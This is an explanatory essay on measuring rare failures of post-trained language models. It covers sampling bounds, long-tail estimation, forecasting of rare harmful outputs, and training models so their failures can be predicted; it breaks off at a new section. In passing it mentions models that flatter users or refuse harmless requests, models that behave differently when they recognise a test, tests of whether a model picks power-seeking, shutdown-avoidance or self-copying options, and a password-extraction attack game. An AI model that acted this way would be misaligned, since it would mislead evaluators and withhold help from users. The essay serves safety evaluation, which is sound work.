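# Whether post-training can make a model as robust and aligned in rare situations as frontier general-purpose models

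## What the question asks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and developers build one in stages. In the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing. All the later training that shapes its behaviour is called post-training. It is why a chatbot answers questions, turns down some requests and keeps a steady manner. Post-training mostly succeeds for everyday requests, but its effect is less clear in situations so rare that neither the training examples nor the usual tests include them. The main question is whether post-training can make a model behave as well in those situations as a frontier general-purpose model, meaning one of the most capable broad-use models of its time, as released by its developer. A second question is how anyone could check a developer's claim that it had.

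### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Pre-training often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training.

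The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert illustrates this with the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the name of George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that same base model, gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. The base model already had the fact, and post-training changed how it responded. A post-trained model can also answer an exam question without being shown examples. Before post-training became routine, Lambert recounts in *Lecture 12*, anyone testing a base model on an exam had to put three to eight or more solved questions before the real one so that the model would continue the pattern.

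Developers usually combine several post-training methods. They can train the model on example answers to sample requests, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. They can also collect preference comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. They train a separate reward model on these comparisons to score preferred answers higher, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the reward can come from that check.

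The training target in the preference method shows where rare situations enter. Developers look for the model that maximises

average over prompts x in D of [ r(x, y) ] − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here D is the set of training prompts, y is the model's answer to prompt x, r is the reward model's score, and β sets how heavily the method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A prompt unlike anything in D adds nothing to that average, so training affects the model's answer to it only through what the model learns from other prompts. D is also small compared with the variety of prompts people write. Lambert puts the training data at about 10,000 worked examples and 100,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and at around a million of each for Tülu 3.

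Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pre-training and post-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but on documents chosen for a purpose. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a standard definition, and applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training. The material is typically more specialised than in pre-training (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions), with some general text mixed in. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training and 100 billion in midtraining, about a sixtieth as much, before a further stage that prepared it for long documents.

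Midtraining makes it harder to isolate the effect of post-training. Developers use midtraining partly to prepare a model for post-training, so *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) judges a midtraining recipe by running all of post-training afterwards and evaluating the finished model. If a model that has gone through both stages behaves well in an unfamiliar situation, midtraining may be partly responsible. An experiment can attribute that behavior to post-training only if it holds the earlier stages fixed.

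### Rare prompts and rare answers

The long tail is the mass of situations that are each rare but together come up often once enough people use a system. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so the daily message count is probably well above the 2025 figure by now. Even at the 2025 figure, a situation that occurs once in a million messages would occur 2,500 times a day, and a test of a few thousand prompts would most likely miss it.

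A situation can be rare because the prompt is unusual. For example, a farmer in the Faroe Islands might photograph the label on a bottle of sheep medicine, sideways and half in shadow, and ask in Faroese how much to give a goat. Quite possibly nobody has asked the model this before. Such prompts make up the input tail, which includes unusual circumstances as well as unusual wording. A model given the ordinary instruction "sort my email" might find a message suggesting that the user's employer has covered up an injury.

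Responses can also be rare, even when the prompt is common. Many people ask how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and a good model nearly always gets it right. But a model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different answers, and one response in a hundred thousand might give a dangerous dose. The output tail is the set of rare responses like this to prompts the model usually handles well. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a single sampled response to a given prompt shows that behaviour.

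A little arithmetic ties the two together. If p(x) is the share of all messages that are of kind x, and q(x) is the elicitation probability of a failure on messages of that kind, the overall failure rate is the sum of p(x) × q(x) over every kind of message. In the input tail p is tiny, and q may be anything up to certainty. In the output tail p is large and q is tiny. Suppose one message in a million is of a kind that the model gets wrong half the time. Suppose also that one message in a thousand is of a kind that it gets wrong once in two thousand tries. Each comes to 1,250 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages. (A prompt can of course be rare and its bad answer rarer still. And a plain count treats a spoiled recipe and a dangerous dose as one failure each, so anyone who cares about harm has to weight the terms.)

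The totals match, but the goat case is harder to find in testing than the paracetamol one. A tester can ask the paracetamol question repeatedly until the bad answer turns up, or estimate how often it would. The goat won't appear in any test unless someone thinks of it or something similar. Developers do try to test rare situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, says the usual pre-release tests consist partly of "stress-tested" situations, which have only a very small chance of arising in real traffic. But a person or a program still had to come up with those situations or pick them out of past conversations.

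### Robustness and alignment

Robustness and alignment are different properties, and a model can have one without the other. A model is robust if its behaviour stays consistent under pressure or unusual input. It is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend.

An assistant can behave robustly without being aligned. Suppose an electronics shop trains one on transcripts from its most successful salespeople. The assistant might steer every customer toward an extended warranty, including those who have no use for one, however they phrase their request. The shop never asked for this behaviour. Another assistant might be aligned in everyday use but not robust. It behaves as the shop would like all week, refusing to give out other customers' addresses, but on the twelfth request it gives one to somebody who claims to be a police officer.

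Post-training can itself cause the first kind of problem. The reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that optimizing heavily for it can produce models that flatter users or refuse harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

Alignment is also harder to define in rare situations than in ordinary use. For common requests, the developer has written guidance and supplied examples that show what it intended. Nobody wrote guidance for the email about the injury, so a judge has to work out what the developer and the user would have wanted. They may have wanted different things, and sensible judges may disagree about whether the model failed.

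A model can also fail because it lacks the ability to do the task. If it misreads the Faroese label because it saw hardly any Faroese in pre-training, better intentions would not have helped, though the harm to the goat is the same. Lambert says pre-training builds a model's knowledge and broad capabilities, which suggests that a weaker base model starts at a disadvantage in unusual situations that post-training may not remove. System-level safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, protect users of a finished product. They can also make the model look better behaved than it is when someone tests the product as a whole.

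### Who has to answer it

The question comes up in at least three practical situations, and an answer that is useful in one may not help in the others.

An outside group, perhaps a university laboratory or a start-up, takes an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run it or train it further. The group adds its own post-training and hopes to match the leading products. It may start from a less capable model. It also knows little about how people use those products, because the conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that laboratories usually cannot share them with outside researchers. The group therefore has to guess which rare inputs its model will receive, both when it picks training examples and when it writes tests.

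A frontier developer may ask the question to find out how much of its usual alignment training matters, or to try a cheaper replacement. It takes a strong checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in training) and gives it far less alignment training than usual. If the released model was trained from the same checkpoint, the two models share their pre-training and most of their ability, so a difference in conduct points to the training that the developer left out or replaced. This comparison is much cleaner than any the outside group can make. A good result would not automatically carry over to the outside group, though, because the checkpoint was already strong and the developer knows what its users ask.

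A company may also want a model for only one kind of work. For example, an insurer might take a model that another firm has already post-trained and train it further on claims. It might settle for parity on claims alone, which involve far fewer situations than a general-purpose model meets. But customers also bring up other things. Someone reporting a house fire may mention that they can't see the point of going on. The insurer needs to know whether the model still responds to this as well as it did before the extra training, and its own tests, which are all about claims, may never check.

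### Three questions that evidence can reach

The available evidence bears on three narrower questions. Answering one does not answer the others, and no single experiment settles the whole question.

The question is whether good behaviour learned in post-training carries over to situations not covered in training. People have held quite different views of how training affects behaviour. Lambert cites the view, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it which style of response to use with people. This view is compatible with either answer. If the model already understands what a considerate and careful reply looks like, a modest amount of training might make it reply that way in every situation. But a style learned from ordinary conversations might not extend beyond them. Experiments that train a model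 on one set of situations and test it on another can show which happens.

Part of the question is whether anyone can measure rare failures. This is hard partly for statistical reasons and partly because testers may not know where to look, and it is harder still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. As a result, a model might behave well in rare situations without anyone being able to show it, and a model with a serious flaw might pass every test.

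One part of the question is whether existing measurements show parity. Showing it requires testing both models in the same situations under the same conditions, and published scores rarely meet that standard. Lambert explains that each laboratory writes its own prompts and runs its own software, both of which affect the score. Outsiders also can't see which public tests a laboratory used to guide development. Alignment is harder still to compare because two developers may want different behaviour from their models. If one wants its model to discuss lock-picking freely and the other wants its model to decline, each model can fully meet its own developer's standard and fail the other's. A fair comparison needs to judge both models against the same description of good behaviour.

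Parity is a relative standard, so it does not guarantee safety. If two models each recommend a dangerous dose once in a hundred thousand answers, they are at parity and both are dangerous. Frontier models fail in rare situations, so matching one means matching its failure rate too. Two models can also have the same overall failure rate but fail in quite different situations, which matters to the people affected. Conversely, the insurer's model could fall short of the frontier in general conversation and still be safe enough for claims, provided a person takes over when the conversation turns to something else. Developers also replace their leading models every few months, sometimes with better-behaved ones and conceivably with worse, so a finding of parity holds for a particular pair of models at a particular date.

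## What a limited number of tests can show

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 conversations at random from real use, runs its new model on all of them and finds no failures. The model's true failure rate could still be well above zero, since a rare failure may not have come up. The developer can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

### What a clean run rules out

If a model fails on a share p of conversations, each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

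(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug companies use it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

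After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.3%, which would allow 3 million failures in a billion queries. The model may be far better than that. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

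A test that finds no failures can still be strong evidence about common ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a result should shift the odds between a higher failure rate and one half as large. Kaur's example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures cuts the odds of the higher one about fourteenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it only multiplies those odds by 0.77. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

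### Showing that two models are equal

Comparing two models takes far more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a frontier model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries and a newly post-trained model does so twice. The standard formula for the number of trials each model needs is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first factor is then about 7.85, the bracket about 0.00003, and the denominator one ten-billionth. The test therefore needs about 2.4 million trials per model, with roughly 24 failures expected from one model and 47 from the other. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes only about 4,670 trials per model.

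A smaller test would probably find no difference between the two models, but that would not show that they fail equally often. With 10,000 trials each, there is about a 74% chance that neither would fail.

No finite test can show that two models fail at exactly the same rate. To show parity, the developer has to choose a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, and then show that the true difference is smaller than that. If both models fail once in 100,000 tries, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than half that rate, it needs nearly 7 million trials per model. If it only wants to show that its model is not worse than the frontier model by more than that margin, it needs about 5 million per model.

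Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the sample size needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers models shrunk to reduce running costs, explains that the sample size then depends on how often the two models disagree on individual items, not on how hard the test is. A shrunken model may well fail on many of the same prompts as the original. But two models from different developers could have the same failure rate and fail on entirely different prompts, in which case using the same prompts doesn't reduce the sample size. So a frontier developer comparing two models trained from one checkpoint may benefit more from this method than an outside group comparing its model with somebody else's.

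### Kinds of input that never come up

All of these calculations count failures but don't account for the kinds of input the tests included. If one kind makes up a share q of traffic, n randomly chosen tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. If it makes up one message in a million, 100,000 such tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

The long tail contains many such kinds. Suppose there are 10,000, each making up one millionth of traffic, for a total of 1%. The 100,000 tests would include about 950 of these kinds and miss the rest. Most of the 950 would come up only once, so if the model gets one of them wrong half the time, the tester has only about an even chance of seeing it fail.

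A tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much traffic belongs to kinds of conversation that have not come up in testing, without knowing what those kinds are. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The tester sorts the test conversations into kinds and counts those that are the only one of their kind. If there are 400 of these among 10,000 conversations, the estimate is that about 4% of traffic belongs to kinds not yet seen.

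To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 conversations and check whether any of the other 9,999 is of the same kind. For exactly 400 of the 10,000 possible choices, none is. The next conversation to arrive is in nearly the same position as the one set aside, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about 400 in 10,000.

The estimate is fairly rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. For 10,000 conversations, the true share is within about 5 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. Based on the guarantee alone, the true share behind the 4% estimate could be anything from zero to 9%. The error is often smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for any mix of traffic.

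The result also depends on what counts as a kind. "A question about medicine" will never be a new kind for a chatbot, but "a question in Faroese about a half-legible label on sheep medicine" nearly always will be. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The paper splits 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, which gives 78 kinds and raises the share of the data in kinds with few examples. With a still finer split, about 95% of the data belongs to kinds with fewer than five examples. For a language model, the useful kinds are narrow enough that success on one member is good evidence about the rest, but it is hard to know in advance how narrow that is.

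The chance of meeting a new kind of failure matters more than the chance of meeting a new kind of input, since the model may handle a new input well. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) put an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. A developer can check this bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. (An ordinary 95% bound is unsafe to use this way, because every extra check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak.) To calculate the bound, they imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler's money grows with each test that reveals no new kind of failure and shrinks with each test that does. As long as the chance is above the threshold, the gambler has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching twenty times the starting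 stake, so reaching that amount is good evidence that the chance has fallen below the threshold.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is still far above one in a million. Like any plain count, the method also ignores how serious each failure is. Li and colleagues point out that sampling cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

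### The 1993 arguments

Aviation engineers encountered these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

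Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained that progress becomes much slower because testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

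They also worked out what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester started with no view about the failure rate, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, a tester would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

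Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show it has not. This is a problem for post-training because further training changes parameters that the model uses for many kinds of answers, while a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines. If a developer finds one failure after 3 million tests and trains it away, those tests no longer give a bound on the failure rate of the model it is about to release.

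In other ways language models are easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only about 1.3 years even at their extreme standard. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight computer is, since its developer can run thousands of copies at once. A target of one failure per million conversations is also far looser than the flight standard. Three million test conversations are expensive, but a large laboratory could run them.

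Testing also requires deciding whether each answer was a failure. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and how the output was judged. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and an automated judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Littlewood and Strigini also complained of being cited for a fixed limit on what testing could establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had never proposed one, and thought the limit depended on the system and the evidence engineers could collect about it.

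### Evidence beyond pass or fail

One reply to the 1993 arguments is that a tester rarely starts from complete ignorance. In Littlewood and Strigini's own model, a well-founded belief that the system is reliable can count much like extra hours of failure-free running. A frontier developer may have such a belief if its previous model came from the same checkpoint, had similar post-training and has already answered billions of messages.

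Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good track record with a long test without failures would raise confidence, but not dramatically. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the tester had no prior view of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The argument from track record is strongest when the new model closely resembles one with a long record in use, and an outside group that post-trains its first model has no such record.

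A second reply is that recording only pass or fail discards useful information. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions about how much of a medicine to take, and neither ever recommends a dangerous amount. One never suggests more than half the dangerous dose, while the other comes within 5% of it several times. The rule of three gives both models the same upper bound of 0.3% on their failure rate, yet most people would worry more about the model with the near misses. A graded risk score keeps this information, and forecasting methods use such scores to estimate the rate of failures that nobody has observed.

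But near misses are only useful if failures lie further along the same scale. Engineers rely on this when they build a structure to withstand more stress than they expect it to bear. Littlewood and Strigini warned that such arguments depend on continuity, which software normally lacks. A model that tends to round doses up might give many near misses before a dangerous answer, but one that occasionally writes grams instead of milligrams would go straight from a correct dose to one a thousand times too large.

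### Choosing what to test again

A tester who can run only a limited number of tests can also choose them more cleverly. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for rare bad answers to prompts that a model usually handles well. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark built around risks named in regulations and company policies. From two small open-weight models, they collected five answers to each prompt, and 150 to each in a separate run.

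One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%. But the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with five safe answers in the short run, 790 drew an unsafe answer in the long one. Five safe answers are very weak evidence about a prompt, because the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%.

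Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the short run to predict how likely the model was to fail on a prompt, based on the prompt's wording and meaning. They used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Retesting the top tenth found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B, whereas a random tenth would find 10%. For Qwen, choosing the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed did nearly as well.

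This method finds more failures with little effort, but three-quarters or more of the hidden ones lay outside the top tenth of the ranking, and the study warns against treating the method as safety certification. Some of the failures may not have been real. The automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers, and each prompt had 150 answers, any of which it could have wrongly flagged as a failure. The ranking also covers only prompts already in the benchmark, so it would not uncover the case of the farmer with the goat.

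Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, searched for inputs that make a model fail. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million at three nines. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth that size, takes 10 million runs. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The errors clustered heavily. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b attempted a problem about a juggler at its low reasoning setting, 82% of its mistakes were on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

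Their method, called importance sampling, learns which values cause errors, tests those more often and corrects the final estimate for the oversampling. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. Most savings were less than tenfold, though, and there were almost none on a problem where one model's errors were more spread out. The greater precision revealed differences that an ordinary accuracy score would not show. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

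Doing the same for alignment would be difficult, because a mathematics problem has a known answer and a few slots to vary, while an email about a covered-up injury has neither. Kim and colleagues also took the majority vote over several attempts as the model's answer, which filters out most one-off slips. That suits a search for inputs that a model reliably gets wrong, but it leaves out much of the output tail, and users normally see a single answer rather than a vote.

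### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate apply only to the traffic from which the tests were drawn. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but some kinds of message are 20 times as common in real use as in the tests. If the model fails only on those kinds, the bound for real use is 2%. The tests give no bound for a kind of message that was absent from the pool. The insurer has this problem with customers who bring up something other than claims.

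A tester can correct for a mismatch between testing and use if its size is known. Li and colleagues weight each test by how common its task is in use compared with how common it was in testing. A developer that deliberately tests ten times as many medical questions as its users ask can use this correction, because it chose the proportions itself. But the correction requires the true proportions and a limit on how far testing and use can differ, and an outside group that has never seen the frontier model's traffic knows neither. A developer can get a closer match by replaying recent conversations, but people may still start asking for different things after the release.

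The tests also have to be independent. A group might write ten scenarios and produce 100 variations of each by changing names and details. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, these 1,000 tests provide little more evidence than ten, and a model with a failure rate as high as 26% could plausibly pass all ten.

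## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

When a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate that depends only on the number of tests. Researchers have found two ways to learn more from the same effort. They can measure how close the model came to failing on each prompt and extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts, or they can make failures artificially common, count them, and correct the estimate for the inflated rate.

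### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict the highest elicitation probability, p, among 100,000 prompts by extrapolating from the values of p measured on perhaps 1,000.

The tester begins by measuring p for every test prompt, which can be cheap. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens gives p without any sampling. Next, the tester converts each p to a score:

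ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 90% has 2.3. The conversion matters because a straight line through the raw probabilities would eventually pass 100%, whereas the score has no upper limit.

Then the tester ranks the scores. Among 1,000 prompts, roughly one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and roughly ten in 1,000 reach the tenth-highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a pattern here. At the high end, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores. If Q is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

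log(1/n) = aQ + b

where a, a negative number, is the slope and b is the intercept. Solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before b.) The tester puts in the number of prompts expected after release, works out Q and converts it back to a probability.

In an invented example, the line gives a score of −1.5 (a p of 1.1%) for the worst prompt in 100 and −1.2 (a p of 3.6%) for the worst in 1,000. The score rises by 0.3 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the predicted score for the worst prompt in 100,000 is −0.6, or a p of about 16%. After release, somebody will probably send a prompt that draws a harmful answer about once in six tries, compared with about once in 28 for the worst prompt the tester would expect to see in 1,000.

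The same line also gives an estimate of the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment is harmful. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and each receives one response, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found real cases in which the overall risk was high even though no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

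### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote the prompts. For each substance, they chose one sentence of harmful instructions and measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would produce it in response to each prompt. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

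Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all combinations of sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give false reassurance.

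If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude and the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still below two percentage points. But for a developer whose model handles billions of prompts, it matters whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

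A fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. So Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale word. The forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, this took at least a million responses for each substance, and 100 responses are too few to measure a p much below 1%. The experiment therefore covers prompts on which the model already fails fairly often.

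In the experiment closest to everyday use, which involved no attacks, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a company sets a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For questions where the model did not favour the bad option under any tested system prompt, they forecast that option's highest probability under a much larger set of prompts. These forecasts were off by 0.19 orders of magnitude on average. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

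Even a good forecast of this kind is coarse for comparing two models. If each forecast is accurate to within a factor of ten, two models with identical forecasts could differ a hundredfold. The method has also not been tested at the scale of a real product. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion messages means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would have required running the billion messages.

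### When the tests lack a rare kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that turns up later. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, using eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

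The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These factors are medians over repeated draws, taken at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, so they overstate the typical error. The test was also small. Still, larger models were no easier to forecast. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the second smallest and 246 for the largest.

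Some of the error comes from chance, because the line depends on only ten scores. Some comes from the shape of the tail, since nothing guarantees that the scores follow a straight line beyond the range of the test. The most troublesome error comes from kinds of prompt that are missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if the test happens to include none of a rare kind, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A better way of fitting the line wouldn't help if scores on common prompts carry no information about scores on rare ones. For example, a tester could measure near misses on paracetamol questions very precisely and learn nothing about how the model handles a Faroese label on a bottle of sheep medicine.

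Adding a fixed safety margin to the forecast would not reliably correct it, because the forecast can be too low or too high. In a separate analysis of the offensive-word score on one small model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores level off near a ceiling while the fitted line keeps rising, but their checks were inconclusive.

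They also proved that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures of difference, yet their worst scores can still differ by any amount. This is possible because a few prompts in a billion barely affect the average but can determine the worst score. An outside group could therefore build a test set that closely resembles a frontier product's traffic and still get the worst case badly wrong.

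### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. The shape of the tail depends on how the model responds to different prompts, which further training can change.

Their training program randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the large one, compares the forecast with the actual scores, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. It then repeats this with new splits. Without a constraint, the program could make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier on the test prompts, so the main version blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk score.

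They tested this on a game in which a model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. Most of the prompts were moderately hard to resist, but about one in 300 was an attack that a search program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the risk scores, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In another test, where a simulated agent had to navigate around traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did.

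The main method changes the model substantially, so Schwarzer and Niekum also built a gentler version for developers who want to keep the model almost unchanged. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. These gains are modest, but the WildChat figure is the best evidence that the idea works on prompts people write. The earlier runs on those prompts had broken the models, which mostly replied in asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence.

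A model trained against a score can also improve the score without becoming safer. The password score was based only on the first token of the reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the retrained model leaked it in none. Ordinary safety training also eliminated the leaks in this test.

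Besides making failures rarer, a group that post-trains its own model can now try to make them easier to predict from a small test. But every experiment tested the model on new examples of the kinds of prompt it had trained on, so the group would still need to think of those kinds beforehand. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The group also can't retrain the frontier model it wants to match, so the forecast for that model would be as unreliable as before.

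### Asking the same question ten thousand times

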